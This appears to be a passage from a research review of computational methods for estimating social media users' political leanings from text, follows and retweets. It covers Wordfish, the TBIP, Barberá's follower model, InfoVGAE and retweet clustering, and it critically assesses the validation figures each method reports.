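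The model misplaces critics when they use their opponents' terms, but this error is limited because politicians often have their own vocabulary for things they oppose. In the Senate speeches, conservatives used "amnesty" when discussing immigration and "broken promises" when discussing health care, and the model places them correctly from these words. Senators mostly make prepared statements in their own party's language, but ordinary users spend more time replying to people they disagree with, so they may well repeat the other side's words more often.

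### Whether it works on ordinary users

Vafa and colleagues tested the model only on politicians. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022) also studied senators in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, using a later version of the model that lets topics and positions change over time.

There are two reasons to expect the TBIP to work less well on people who aren't senators. The first is that they may not have written enough. The senators averaged about 2,100 tweets each. The TBIP assumes that positions follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it needs evidence from an author's words to move them away from the centre. Someone with a dozen political posts would probably stay close to zero and look like a moderate, whatever their views.

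The other reason is that most people's posts are not about politics, so the main difference in how they use words need not be political either. Burnham (2024), in *Semantic Scaling*, gives the example of the question "What do y'all think about Biden?", which expresses no opinion. But "y'all" is more common in the American South, where more people dislike Biden, so a model that counts words may treat the word as a sign of hostility to him.

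Temporão and colleagues (2018), in *Ideological Scaling of Social Media Users*, tried to avoid the second problem by using politicians' tweets to define the scale. They first applied Wordfish to tweets by election candidates, keeping only phrases that enough candidates used. This gave each phrase a political weight and a baseline frequency. They then held those numbers fixed and estimated only a position and an overall level of activity for each ordinary user. They call the list of weighted phrases a dynamic lexicon because they rebuild it for each election. The method requires a list of candidates but no labelled users.

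They checked the results against answers to Vote Compass, an online questionnaire that compares people's policy views with those of the parties. Vote Compass had recruited 62,430 Twitter users who agreed to link their accounts to their answers, which gave each person a reference position that did not depend on what they posted. Only 2,636 people, about 4 per cent, remained in the final samples, which required at least 25 two-word phrases from the lexicon and at least three followed candidates. The table gives correlations with the survey positions.

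| Method | Canada 2015 (1,717 users) | New Zealand 2014 (123) | Quebec 2014 (796) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordfish, all phrases | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Wordfish, political phrases only | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Dynamic lexicon | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

At the best of these figures, 0.43, the text positions account for only 18 per cent of the variation in the survey positions, and in Quebec they account for 4 per cent. Most of the improvement over plain Wordfish in Canada came from discarding non-political phrases, with a smaller gain from fixing the weights in advance, whereas in Quebec only the fixed weights helped. The New Zealand sample is too small for its differences to mean much.

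These numbers are far below the 0.87 that Wordfish achieved on senators' tweets, but besides the kind of user, the tests differ in party system and measure. Separating two parties raises the senators' correlation, whereas these users lived in places with several parties and were judged on their policy views. For the candidates themselves, the dynamic lexicon's positions correlated strongly with positions estimated from their followers, but only weakly within parties.

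Temporão and colleagues suggest several explanations for the poor results on the public. Ordinary people may hold less consistent views than politicians, a campaign may be too short to collect enough text, or non-political phrases may still be adding noise. Inconsistent views cannot be the main explanation, because positions estimated from which candidates the same users followed correlated at 0.63 to 0.76 with the same survey answers. Restricting the test to people who said they were very interested in politics hardly changed the results. Adding the text positions to the follow-based ones never improved the correlation by more than 1 per cent.

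Recent comparisons don't settle whether the TBIP would do better than Wordfish here. Parschan ran 17 algorithms, including both, on manifestos, speeches and political tweets from Germany and the United States, but combined the results into one score per party. The TBIP was among the algorithms most sensitive to their settings. Once party and type of text were accounted for, about a third of the remaining variation in its scores came from changes in settings that moved all the parties in the same direction, compared with essentially none for Wordfish. The number of topics was one of the two settings that mattered most. A common shift preserves the order of the parties, and on German manifestos the order was mostly stable. But the shift would matter to anyone who used a fixed point on the scale to divide left-wing users from right-wing ones.

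Analyzing what posts mean may help more than improving a model of word counts. Burnham's method uses a language model to classify whether each post supports or opposes something, such as whether it implies that the author supports Republicans. It then counts each user's classifications and estimates the user's position with a formula much like the one for votes. This directly addresses the Sessions problem, because an attack on DACA is classified as opposition. The researcher needs more political knowledge at the outset to choose the issues, keywords and statements to test.

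For 10,000 politically active Twitter users, the resulting positions correlated at 0.9 with positions estimated from the accounts they followed. Both sets of scores fall into two camps, so much of that agreement may again come from telling the camps apart. Burnham then had an assistant read 25 political tweets by each of the 100 users on whom the methods disagreed most. The assistant's judgements correlated at 0.75 with the text-based positions and at 0.18 with the follow-based ones, but the comparison favoured the text method because the assistant read only tweets.

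Criticism remains difficult to interpret even when a method recognises it. When Burnham applied the method to Congress using all the issues together, it placed Ocasio-Cortez and her allies further right than most observers would, because they criticised Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues did. The Twitter users in the study had each written at least 15 posts about politicians or political groups and at least 15 about policy, which made them much easier to classify than the politically quiet users whom Cohen and Ruths' classifier could barely tell apart.

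## Positions estimated from follows and reposts

Someone who hardly ever posts about politics may still follow a few politicians or repost them. Network methods estimate people's politics from these connections and ignore the words, so they can work for users whose posts contain almost nothing a text method could use. Researchers usually compare text methods with network methods, which are hard to outperform.

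### Following as a kind of vote

Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, treats the decision to follow a political account much as political scientists treat a vote on a bill. In his model, the probability that user i follows account j is

P(follow) = σ(α(j) + β(i) − γ × (θ(i) − φ(j))²)

where σ is the S-shaped function from the model of legislators' votes. The other terms are:

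- θ(i) is the user's ideal point and φ(j) is the account's. The model squares the distance between them, so a large gap counts for much more than a small one.
- γ sets how much distance matters compared with everything else.
- α(j) is the account's popularity. Barack Obama had far more followers than an ordinary member of Congress, for reasons that had little to do with ideology.
- β(i) is how readily the user follows political accounts at all, which may reflect an interest in politics or just a habit of following many people.

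Suppose γ = 1 and β = −2, and take two politicians who are both at −1, one little known (α = 1) and one famous (α = 3). With these invented numbers, the chances of a follow are:

| User's position | Little-known politician | Famous politician |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| +1 | 0.7% | 5% |

A user at −1 is about 40 times as likely as a user at +1 to follow the little-known politician, but only about 15 times as likely to follow the famous one. Following a little-known politician is therefore stronger evidence of a user's political leaning.

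The follows are the only data, and the model estimates everything else from them. Barberá first estimated the political accounts' positions from 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them, then used those positions to place everyone else. As with the topic model, the direction of the scale is arbitrary, and so are its centre and spread. He therefore set the centre and spread in advance, and fixed the direction by giving left-wing politicians a starting position of −1 and right-wing ones +1.

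Those starting values use the politicians' parties, but the choice of accounts is probably the more important political input. People also resemble those they follow in age, region and taste, so the main dimension in a model of every Twitter account might not be political. For the United States, Barberá used 318 accounts with more than 5,000 followers each, belonging to national politicians, parties, news outlets and political journalists, and did not need labels for ordinary users.

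### Donations, voter registration and stated party

These 318 accounts had 32.9 million followers. Barberá kept only those who had tweeted at least 100 times, had tweeted in the past six months, had at least 25 followers of their own, lived in the United States and followed at least three of the 318 accounts. He also required at least three mentions of Obama or Mitt Romney before the 2012 election. This left 301,537 people, less than 1 per cent of the followers. Many of those removed were spam bots, inactive or abroad, but the rules also excluded real Americans with only a passing interest in politics.

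He then searched public records for the remaining users by name and place, and found 2,707 who had donated to political campaigns. Of the 1,649 to the left of the median voter, 98 per cent had given to Democrats, and of the 1,058 to the right, 90 per cent had given to Republicans. Guessing party from the positions would therefore have been right for about 95 per cent of donors, compared with about 64 per cent for always guessing Democrat. The positions also correlated at 0.80 with those estimated from the donations.

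Barberá matched another 2,462 users to Ohio's voter file. Most registered Republicans were to the right of most registered Democrats, though he gives no accuracy figure for this test. In the file, which goes back to 2000, people who had registered as Democrats at least five times more often than as Republicans were substantially more liberal than those who had mostly registered as Republicans. Across states, the median user's position correlated more closely with the share of residents holding liberal opinions (0.88) than with Obama's share of the vote (0.79), which suggests that the scale measures ideology more than party loyalty.

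Donors are unusually committed, so their result is best compared with the 84 per cent that Cohen and Ruths' text classifier achieved on openly partisan users. Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026) collected a sample closer to the general public, made up of experiment participants who had said which party they identified with. Follow-based positions contradicted the stated party of 18 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans. Most of these mismatched users were only weakly or moderately attached to their party. This is a much better result than text classification achieved on quiet users, although the sample left out 137 people who followed too few political accounts to be placed.

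Barberá's estimated positions for members of Congress correlated with positions based on their votes at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. The gap between the parties alone can produce correlations this high, but he also reports correlations of 0.55 among Republicans and 0.61 among Democrats. Who follows a politician therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to whether they are moderate or radical within their party, perhaps slightly better than the politician's own tweets.

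### InfoVGAE

*Unsupervised Belief Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) presents InfoVGAE, a neural network that places users and posts in the same space. It needs only a record of who posted or reposted what, whereas Barberá's model needs a list of political accounts.

The network's input is a graph whose nodes are users and "claims". On Twitter, a claim is a tweet together with all its retweets, and a link joins each claim to everyone who posted or retweeted it. The network does not use the tweets' text. In a test on Congress, Li and colleagues treated members as users and bills as claims, with separate kinds of link for yes votes, no votes and abstentions.

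The first half of the network, the encoder, turns this graph into positions. Each node starts with numbers that only identify it. At each layer, the encoder mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and sets negative values to zero. Two users who retweet the same posts therefore get similar numbers even if they have never interacted. The last layer gives each node an average and a spread on each of three axes. The network draws each coordinate at random from the bell curve with that average and spread, then replaces any negative coordinate with zero.

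The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the graph from the positions. It scores a possible link between nodes i and j as

σ(z(i) · z(j))

where z is a node's position and the dot has the same meaning as in the formula for cosine similarity. A user at (2, 0, 0) and a post at (1.5, 0, 0) get a score of 0.95. If the post is at (0, 1.5, 0) instead, the score is 0.5. No coordinate is negative, so 0.5 is the lowest possible score. The scores are therefore useful for ranking pairs but are not realistic probabilities, since most users retweet only a tiny fraction of posts.

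Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as large as possible (the loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed):

E[log p(A | Z)] − β(t) × KL(q(Z | A) ‖ p(Z)) − λ × TC(Z)

Here A is the graph and Z is the set of positions.

- The first term rewards positions from which the decoder can rebuild the graph.
- The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises the encoder for moving a node's distribution, q, away from a common default, p. If this penalty is too strong, every node stays at the default and the positions contain no information. A controller borrowed from engineering therefore adjusts the weight β(t) during training, lowering it when the divergence is below a chosen target and raising it when the divergence is above.
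- The third term penalises total correlation, which is zero when the three coordinates are statistically independent. To estimate it, a second network learns to tell real positions from fakes made by shuffling each coordinate among the nodes. The penalty, whose strength is λ, grows as the real positions become easier to tell from the fakes.

Requiring coordinates to be non-negative also makes the axes easier to interpret. The decoder gives its lowest score to positions at right angles, and without negative coordinates, two positions can be at right angles only if they have no axis in common. This pushes opposing camps onto different axes, so each user can be assigned to a camp by their largest coordinate, without clustering. A user who shares views with both camps can have positive coordinates on both axes. Li and colleagues keep the axes with the largest totals and name them by hand.

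The researchers tested InfoVGAE on 1.15 million tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, on tweets about the Ukrainian singer Jamala's disputed win at Eurovision 2016, and on votes from the 105th Congress in the late 1990s. They compared it with several methods, including matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of users and posts with two smaller tables, and DeepWalk, which learns from random walks through the graph. They also compared it with Darwish and colleagues' clustering method and TIMME, a graph network with supervised and unsupervised versions. The table gives F1 scores.

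| Method | Election: users | Election: posts | Eurovision: users | Eurovision: posts | Congress: members | Congress: bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| DeepWalk | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Darwish and colleagues | 0.75 | – | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| TIMME, unsupervised | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | – | 0.96 | – |
| InfoVGAE | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
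| TIMME, supervised | 0.91 | – | 0.88 | – | 0.99 | – |

InfoVGAE has the best unsupervised score in every column, but its lead on users is negligible. The published precision and recall for the election are consistent with one side having 67 test users, of whom InfoVGAE identified 56, unsupervised TIMME 55 and DeepWalk 54. In Congress, even matrix factorisation separates the parties almost perfectly. Labels helped little, since supervised TIMME was ahead by at most 0.03.

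InfoVGAE's lead is larger on posts, though the election figures for posts appear to depend on only 27 posts from one side. On bills, InfoVGAE scored 0.96, and the next-best method, which was designed for networks of support and opposition, scored 0.85.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Allowing negative coordinates lowered the Twitter scores most, from 0.87 to 0.62 for Eurovision users and from 0.73 to 0.49 for election posts. Removing the controller lowered the score for bills from 0.96 to 0.66. Removing the total correlation penalty barely affected the results for users but lowered the score for Eurovision posts from 0.65 to 0.51.

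Ignoring text helps with sarcasm and with criticism that borrows an opponent's words, which caused the topic model's error about Jeff Sessions. In one tweet, Donald Trump wrote that Democrats would never put up with an election stolen by Republicans. By itself, the tweet looks like an accusation against Republicans, but InfoVGAE ranked it among the five most pro-Trump posts because of who had shared it.

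Each Twitter test covers one two-sided dispute, so it measures stance on that dispute rather than party identification. In the election test, the human graders labelled only the 844 most retweeted claims, which have more links than most and so should be easier to place.

### Maps for countries with many parties

A single scale suits the United States better than most of Europe. When Barberá applied his model to five European countries, its ordering of the parties mostly agreed with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties' positions. But it gave the British Liberal Democrats almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time. In the Netherlands, it placed the left-wing Socialist Party and the right-wing Party for Freedom closer to the centre than the experts did. He suggests that the model was combining two political dimensions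 into one.

Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025), in *A political cartography of news sharing*, used two dimensions for Germany. They collected the followers of 433 members of parliament and kept the 1.2 million who followed at least three. Barberá's estimation procedure is slow on so many people, so they used correspondence analysis, a faster technique that gives similar positions. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each politician, and replaces each entry with

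(p(i, j) − r(i) × c(j)) / √(r(i) × c(j))

If n is the total number of follows, p(i, j) is 1/n when user i follows politician j and 0 otherwise. The user's share of all follows is r(i), and the politician's share is c(j). Their product is the value of p(i, j) expected if users chose politicians without regard to politics, so the entry shows whether a follow is more or less common than expected. The technique then finds the few directions, called components, that account for most of the pattern in the table, and gives every user and politician a coordinate on each.

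Dividing out popularity this way should have the same effect as α and β in Barberá's formula, but in Germany it did not fully work. Politicians' positions on the second component had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their follower counts, and members of the same party were spread widely along it. Gaisbauer and colleagues concluded that this component measured fame, so they built their political map from the first and third components instead of the first two.

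To give the axes political meanings, Gaisbauer and colleagues placed each party at the average position of its members of parliament and rotated the map one degree at a time. At each angle, they measured how well the horizontal axis matched the experts' left-right ratings and how well the vertical axis matched each of 32 other ratings. Four of these fitted about equally well at similar angles: scepticism towards elites, European integration, the EU's internal market and trade protectionism. They averaged the four angles and treated the vertical axis as a blend of the four ratings. In the final map, the horizontal axis correlated with the left-right ratings at 0.94, and the vertical axis with each of its four ratings at more than 0.9.

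These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they cover only seven parties, the researchers chose the angle and the second axis to make them high, and the far-right AfD is so far from the other parties that it could produce much of the agreement by itself. They support the names of the axes but don't test whether individual users are in the right place.

On the left-right axis alone, readers who share articles from *Welt* look fairly similar to those who share the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. On the full map, which adds the second dimension, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* has more in common with the left-leaning *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and only *Welt* gets many shares from the region around the AfD.

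In *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026) placed 978,206 followers of 883 French members of parliament on 16 scales from two waves of the expert survey. They predicted each scale from a weighted sum of up to ten components, choosing the weights that best reproduced the experts' ratings of the parties, rather than turning a map. The resulting party positions correlated with the experts' at 0.94 on average. This agreement was almost automatic, because ten weights and a constant can exactly match any set of ratings for eleven parties, and only a penalty on large weights prevented a perfect fit. Their comparison with users' profile descriptions of themselves is a better check, because the method had not used those descriptions.

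Neither map assigns users to parties. A researcher could assign each user to the nearest party, but two parties that share an audience would be hard to tell apart.

Researchers can use reposts to sort users into blocs without expert ratings. Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?*, built networks from Finnish retweets that named a political party, removed users with only one connection and clustered the rest. Statistically, five groups fit best for 2015–2019 and three for 2019–2023, but they used three for both so that they could compare the periods. They used the accounts of election candidates to identify the groups as a liberal left, a moderate right and a conservative right. Candidates of the National Coalition Party appeared in both right-wing blocs, so a user's bloc indicates a side but not necessarily a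 party.

### Why connections carry so much information

Barberá points out that following someone uses up part of a person's limited attention, and that reading opponents can be unpleasant. A plain repost goes further than a follow because it shows someone else's words to one's own followers, usually in agreement. Both are choices among politicians or posts available to everyone, so they resemble votes more than ordinary writing does.

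Retweets also follow political lines closely. In the 2012 campaign, 85 per cent of retweets that mentioned Obama or Romney were between users with similar positions. Liberals took 18 per cent of their retweets from moderates and conservatives, while conservatives took 7 per cent of theirs from liberals and moderates. This evidence is partly circular, because the positions were estimated from follows and people tend to retweet accounts they follow. However, a third of the users who retweeted Obama during the campaign did not follow him.

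Follows cover more users than reposts or text do. Of Obama's 21.5 million followers, 21.2 million did not retweet him once in the last months of the campaign. Users near the centre of Barberá's scale made up almost 40 per cent of his sample but wrote only 21 per cent of the tweets about the candidates. A method that relies on posting therefore has the least data on moderates, whereas people who never post can follow just as many accounts as those who do. This may be why Temporão and colleagues found that follows predicted people's survey answers much better than their tweets did.

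Follows are probably also more stable than retweets. Vendeville and colleagues preferred them because a dominant event can change who retweets whom. Their study period included the invasion of Ukraine and a bitter dispute over French pensions, either of which could have split users along lines that had little to do with their usual politics.

### Users whom networks miss or misplace

Most network studies exclude people with few connections. A user who follows two senators from the same party might be a supporter, a constituent or a lobbyist, and the usual minimum of three political accounts only slightly reduces the uncertainty. In the German study, only 60 per cent of the news links came from users who followed enough politicians for their position to be estimated. In Finland, a median of 18 per cent of the people discussing climate politics each week had no bloc, and in the worst week it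 was 76 per cent. Barberá proposed placing people who follow no politicians by looking at which politically interested users they follow, but this would rely even more on the assumption that people share the politics of those they follow.

People who follow their opponents cause a different kind of error, because the model treats every follow as a sign of closeness. A parliamentary journalist may follow politicians from every party, and the model will place that journalist near the centre with a high β, just as it would a moderate with a strong interest in politics. It will also place an activist who follows opponents to monitor them too close to the centre. Plain retweets are less vulnerable to this error, since people can monitor opponents without sharing their posts.

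The same behaviour can distort the estimated positions of politicians. Shen and colleagues found that standard estimates were inconsistent over time. Between 2015 and 2022, the estimated positions of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton moved about halfway towards zero, probably because their audiences had grown to include more people who disagreed with them, not because all three had become moderates. Keeping the old estimates does not solve the problem, because studies that continued to use the 2015 positions also misplaced some ordinary users. Updating the list of political accounts moved the estimated positions of several Democrats from the right to the left.

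Shen and colleagues recommend combining follows with the text of users' tweets, and report that this identifies people's positions better, especially at the extremes. Part of their evidence is that the combined method places Democratic and Republican elites further apart, but wider separation doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. When Temporão and colleagues checked estimated positions against survey answers, they found that adding text barely improved the estimates. Text may help more with famous politicians, whose followers come from across the political spectrum, than with ordinary users.

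### Access to the data in 2026

All of these studies, including those published in 2026, use data from 2023 or earlier. Twitter, now X, put its data interface behind an expensive paywall in February 2023, the same month Vendeville and colleagues collected their data on French followers. They add that data from Reddit and Facebook are not easy to get either.

European law may restore some of this access. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualified researchers use public data to study "systemic risks" in the European Union. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of that to X's treatment of researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found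 that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, delayed applications, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data independently.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. X is to give eligible researchers free access through its data interface and decide on applications much faster, as MediaPost reported in *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. It has six months to do so, until January 2027. A board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), and the Commission has said it will watch the points the board raised. The fine is still in dispute. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the effort to overturn it.

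For follower studies, limits on how much data a researcher can collect may matter as much as permission to collect it. A text study can work with a sample of posts, but Vendeville and colleagues needed the complete follower lists of nearly 900 politicians, and their final network alone contained 9.6 million links. A researcher with free access but a small daily quota could not repeat their work.

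## One clustering pipeline fed with retweets and then with text

Researchers can sort users by their retweets, without follower data or a list of politicians. Darwish and colleagues clustered Twitter users by the accounts they retweeted. Rashed, Kutlu and colleagues (2020), in *Embeddings-Based Clustering for Target Specific Stances*, followed the same steps but used the text of users' tweets. They also ran the retweet method on their own users, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of input. Both methods detect a stance towards a single target, such as a president, and most of the tests have only two sides.

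### Clustering by retweeted accounts

Darwish and colleagues compared the most active users in a dispute by the share of their retweets that went to each account, then placed them on a two-dimensional map and clustered them.

To find out which version worked best, they collected three sets of tweets from 2018 and labelled some of the users as supporters or opponents.

| Subject | Users | Labelled users | Source of the labels |
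|---|---|---|---|
| Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court | 687,194 | 48,854 | 50 users labelled by hand, then label propagation |
| Donald Trump and the midterm elections | 1,129,459 | 13,731 | Hashtags in profiles |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the Turkish elections | 3,184,659 | 233,971 | Party names and hashtags in profiles, then label propagation |

Label propagation spreads the labels of a few known users to others who share the same posts. The labels were used only to score the clustering.

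Darwish and colleagues drew random samples of 50,000, 100,000, 250,000 and 1 million tweets, with five samples of each size from each dataset. On every sample they tried 72 set-ups, which were all the combinations of:

- three ways of making the map: UMAP, an older relative called t-SNE, and a force-directed layout, which treats similar users as if springs joined them
- two clustering algorithms, Mean Shift and DBSCAN
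- the 500, 1,000 or 5,000 most active users
- four descriptions of a user: the accounts they retweeted, the exact tweets they posted or retweeted, their hashtags, or all three together

A set-up counted as successful if, on average over the 15 samples of a given size, it produced at least two clusters, reached a purity of at least 80 per cent and assigned at least 30 per cent of the users to a cluster. The last condition is lenient, since it allows a set-up to leave 70 per cent of the users unassigned.

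The combination that Darwish and colleagues recommend is retweeted accounts, UMAP and Mean Shift. It gave these results:

| Tweets in sample | Users | Purity | Users assigned to a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 39.2% |
| 250,000 | 1,000 | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 98.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 99.3% | 78.6% |

They chose 250,000 tweets and 1,000 users as the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Some of the failed set-ups put all the users they clustered into one group, which gave a purity of about 59.5 per cent. A blind guess would do roughly as well, so 98.8 per cent is a large improvement. The paper's text compares the chosen set-up with a supervised classifier using figures of 99.1 and 70.6 per cent, but those figures belong to the force-directed layout.

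The amount of data made a big difference. No set-up succeeded with 50,000 tweets, probably because the users had too few retweets in common. Hashtags alone failed at every sample size. Darwish and colleagues don't explain why, but a hashtag is weaker evidence of agreement than a retweet, because opponents can use it too. Rashed and colleagues later found critics of Erdoğan using his supporters' hashtags.

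Reducing the number of dimensions was essential. When Darwish and colleagues applied Mean Shift directly to the full retweet vectors, it never produced more than one cluster, which contained over 95 per cent of the users. Two dimensions were enough, and adding more did not change the results, although De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering on two-dimensional maps. A division into two large camps is probably simple enough to survive the distortions of such a map.

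The choice of clustering algorithm mattered too. UMAP with Mean Shift gave the same result on each of five runs, and its purity hardly changed when the number of neighbours varied from 5 to 50. DBSCAN was much more sensitive to its neighbourhood radius. As the radius shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 and then 0.05, purity rose from 70.4 to 95.9 and then 98.9 per cent, but the average number of clusters rose from 1.3 to 2.3 and then 16.8. Choosing by purity alone would mean using the smallest radius, and someone would then have to name about 17 clusters.

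To help people name the clusters, Darwish and colleagues give each account a score

V = 2a / (a + b) − 1

where a is the account's share of all retweets inside the cluster and b is its share outside. V is 1 for an account that only the cluster retweets and 0 for one that is equally popular inside and outside. They keep accounts with a V of at least 0.8, which are at least nine times as popular inside the cluster, and rank them by V multiplied by the number of retweets. In the Kavanaugh data, a producer at the left-leaning channel MSNBC came top in one cluster, while Fox News and Trump were among the top three in the other. Anyone who follows American politics could name these clusters at once.

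### Comparison with a classifier trained on 100 users

Darwish and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on the retweets of 100 labelled users. It had a precision of 86.0 per cent and a recall of 95.3 per cent. They compared these figures with the clusters' purity and the share of users assigned to clusters, and concluded that clustering is more precise but classifies fewer users.

The comparison slightly favours clustering, because the classifier's recall counts only correctly labelled users, whereas the share assigned to a cluster includes mistakes. At 98.8 per cent purity, clustering places about 71 per cent of all users correctly. Treating that share as recall gives an F1 of about 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. The classifier also seems to have had the harder test, since it had to classify all the remaining labelled users in each sample, while the pipeline handled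 only the most active ones.

By this measure, an hour or two of labelling was worth the effort. But Darwish and colleagues wanted a reliable core of users on each side for training another classifier, and precision matters more than coverage for that purpose.

### How label propagation affects the test

In the Kavanaugh data, Darwish and colleagues labelled the 50 most prolific users by hand and found 35 supporters and 15 opponents. They then labelled other users as supporters if they had retweeted at least 15 tweets that the known supporters had written or retweeted, and none from the known opponents. The threshold for opponents was six tweets, because the first 50 users included fewer opponents.

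Someone who retweeted 14 tweets from the supporters and none from the opponents got no label. Someone who retweeted 40 from the supporters and one from the opponents also got no label, despite almost certainly being a supporter. The rule therefore labels only people who retweet one side a lot and never retweet the other. Darwish and colleagues acknowledge that label propagation favours users with more extreme views, as do Stefanov, Darwish and colleagues (2019) in *Predicting the Topical Stance and Political Leaning of Media using Tweets*.

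Testing the retweet method against these labels is also partly circular. Two users with the same propagated label have both retweeted from one pool of tweets and not the other. The pipeline then compares users by the accounts they retweeted, so it is likely to find these two similar because of the same behaviour that determined their labels. High purity on such users shows that they fall into two groups with separate retweeting habits. Only the first 50 labels and a check of 50 more users, all of whom had the right label, link those groups to opinions about Kavanaugh.

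The Trump dataset avoids this circularity because its labels came from profile hashtags. Darwish and colleagues labelled 7,421 users as supporters because their profiles contained #MAGA, and 6,310 as opponents because theirs contained #resist, #neverTrump or a similar hashtag. When they checked 50 of these users by hand, 49 had the right label. They tried label propagation here too, but dropped it because it added only 12 per cent more users. However, people who put a political slogan in their profile are as openly partisan as Cohen and Ruths' "active" users, so this test is also easy.

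Moreover, the rule works only on profiles. *TwiUSD* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same hashtags to tweet text and compared the results with hand-assigned labels. Of 161 users labeled pro-Trump because they had tweeted #MAGA, 128 opposed him. The sample contained far more opponents than supporters, which made the result worse, but people clearly use a slogan differently when arguing about it than when describing themselves.

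Darwish and colleagues report only averages over the three datasets, not a separate result for the Trump users. Rashed and colleagues ran the retweet method on all 13,731 of those users and got a precision of 94 per cent, lower than the three-dataset average of 98.8 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the labels, but this test also included less active users.

The best evidence that circularity does not explain the high purity comes from six further American topics, including gun control, immigration and vaccines. Darwish and colleagues clustered 1,000 users on each topic with the recommended settings. A person who knew US politics then hand-labelled 25 randomly selected users per topic from the two largest clusters, so none of these labels came from label propagation. Purity was 98.0 per cent, and the clusters covered 86.5 per cent of users. This was also a fair test of the settings,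 because Darwish and colleagues had chosen them on other data.

The remaining problem is that all these labels describe people who are easy to label. Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, found on Reddit that models for inferring political leaning did not generalize between users who signalled their politics in different ways. A score for people who declare their side, or who retweet only one side, is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works on anyone else.

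### Why leaving users out raises purity

Purity counts only the users the algorithm assigns to a cluster. As an invented example, suppose a method is right about 99 per cent of 700 committed users and 70 per cent of 300 uncertain ones. If it assigns everyone, it gets 903 of the 1,000 right, a purity of 90.3 per cent. If it leaves out the uncertain users, purity rises to 99 per cent, but it assigns only 693 users correctly.

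A density-based algorithm is likely to leave out users whose leaning is uncertain. People who retweet only one side have many close neighbours and end up in a dense part of the map. Someone who retweets both sides, or mostly retweets accounts that few others retweet, is more likely to end up in a sparse area, where Mean Shift treats them as an outlier.

The recommended set-up left out 28 per cent of the 1,000 users. Assigning these users a side at random would give an accuracy of about 85 per cent over all 1,000. A method forced to place everyone could do better, since even users who are hard to place leave some clues, but its accuracy would almost certainly be well below 98.8 per cent.

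The pipeline excludes far more users before the clustering begins. Stefanov and colleagues applied the method to eight American topics, each with between 194,245 and 1,175,081 people who had tweeted about it. They clustered between 545 and 901 users per topic, less than 0.3 per cent in every case. They then trained a classifier on the two largest clusters and applied it to everyone who had retweeted at least five accounts, keeping only predictions with a confidence above 80 per cent. Even with this extension, the method covered less than 5 per cent of the users on any topic.

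Samih and Darwish (2020), in *A Few Topical Tweets are Enough for Effective Stance Detection*, studied the users this process misses. They selected users with fewer than five tweets on a topic, most with only one or two, and had them labeled by hand. The retweet method could not assign any of these users to a cluster.

They then downloaded the general timelines of 373 of these users and added their retweets on all subjects. With these, the method was right 95.6 per cent of the time. The result suggests that people who say little about a dispute still reveal their side through the accounts they retweet on other subjects. But the annotator had skipped anyone whose stance was unclear even after searching their other tweets, so the most ambiguous people were missing from this test as well. Of the 15 users the method misclassified, five mostly retweeted accounts about subjects such as music, art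 and cars.

The annotators in Niu and colleagues' study were less selective. They labelled 16,211 users by whether they were for Joe Biden or Trump, against him, or neither, with an average of only three tweets per user. Darwish and colleagues' method had an average F1 of 0.35 for Biden and 0.38 for Trump on these users, while RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on labelled users, scored 0.79 and 0.76. Three tweets contain almost no data that the retweet method can use, and there is no reason to expect people with no clear opinion to form their own cluster. The test is harsh, but many social media users resemble the ones in it.

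### The same steps applied to text

Rashed and colleagues studied the Turkish elections of June 2018. They needed a method that could cope with Turkish, which builds long words out of many parts, and that didn't depend on a feature specific to Twitter. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as Erdoğan, and collect each user's tweets that contain a keyword for it.
2. Convert each tweet into a vector of 512 numbers with Google's multilingual sentence encoder, a neural network that had already learned from text in 16 languages. It splits words into smaller pieces, which helps with Turkish.
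3. Average the vectors of each user's tweets.
4. Use UMAP to place the users on a two-dimensional map.
5. Cluster the users with HDBSCAN.

As in the first study, clustering without UMAP gave poor results.

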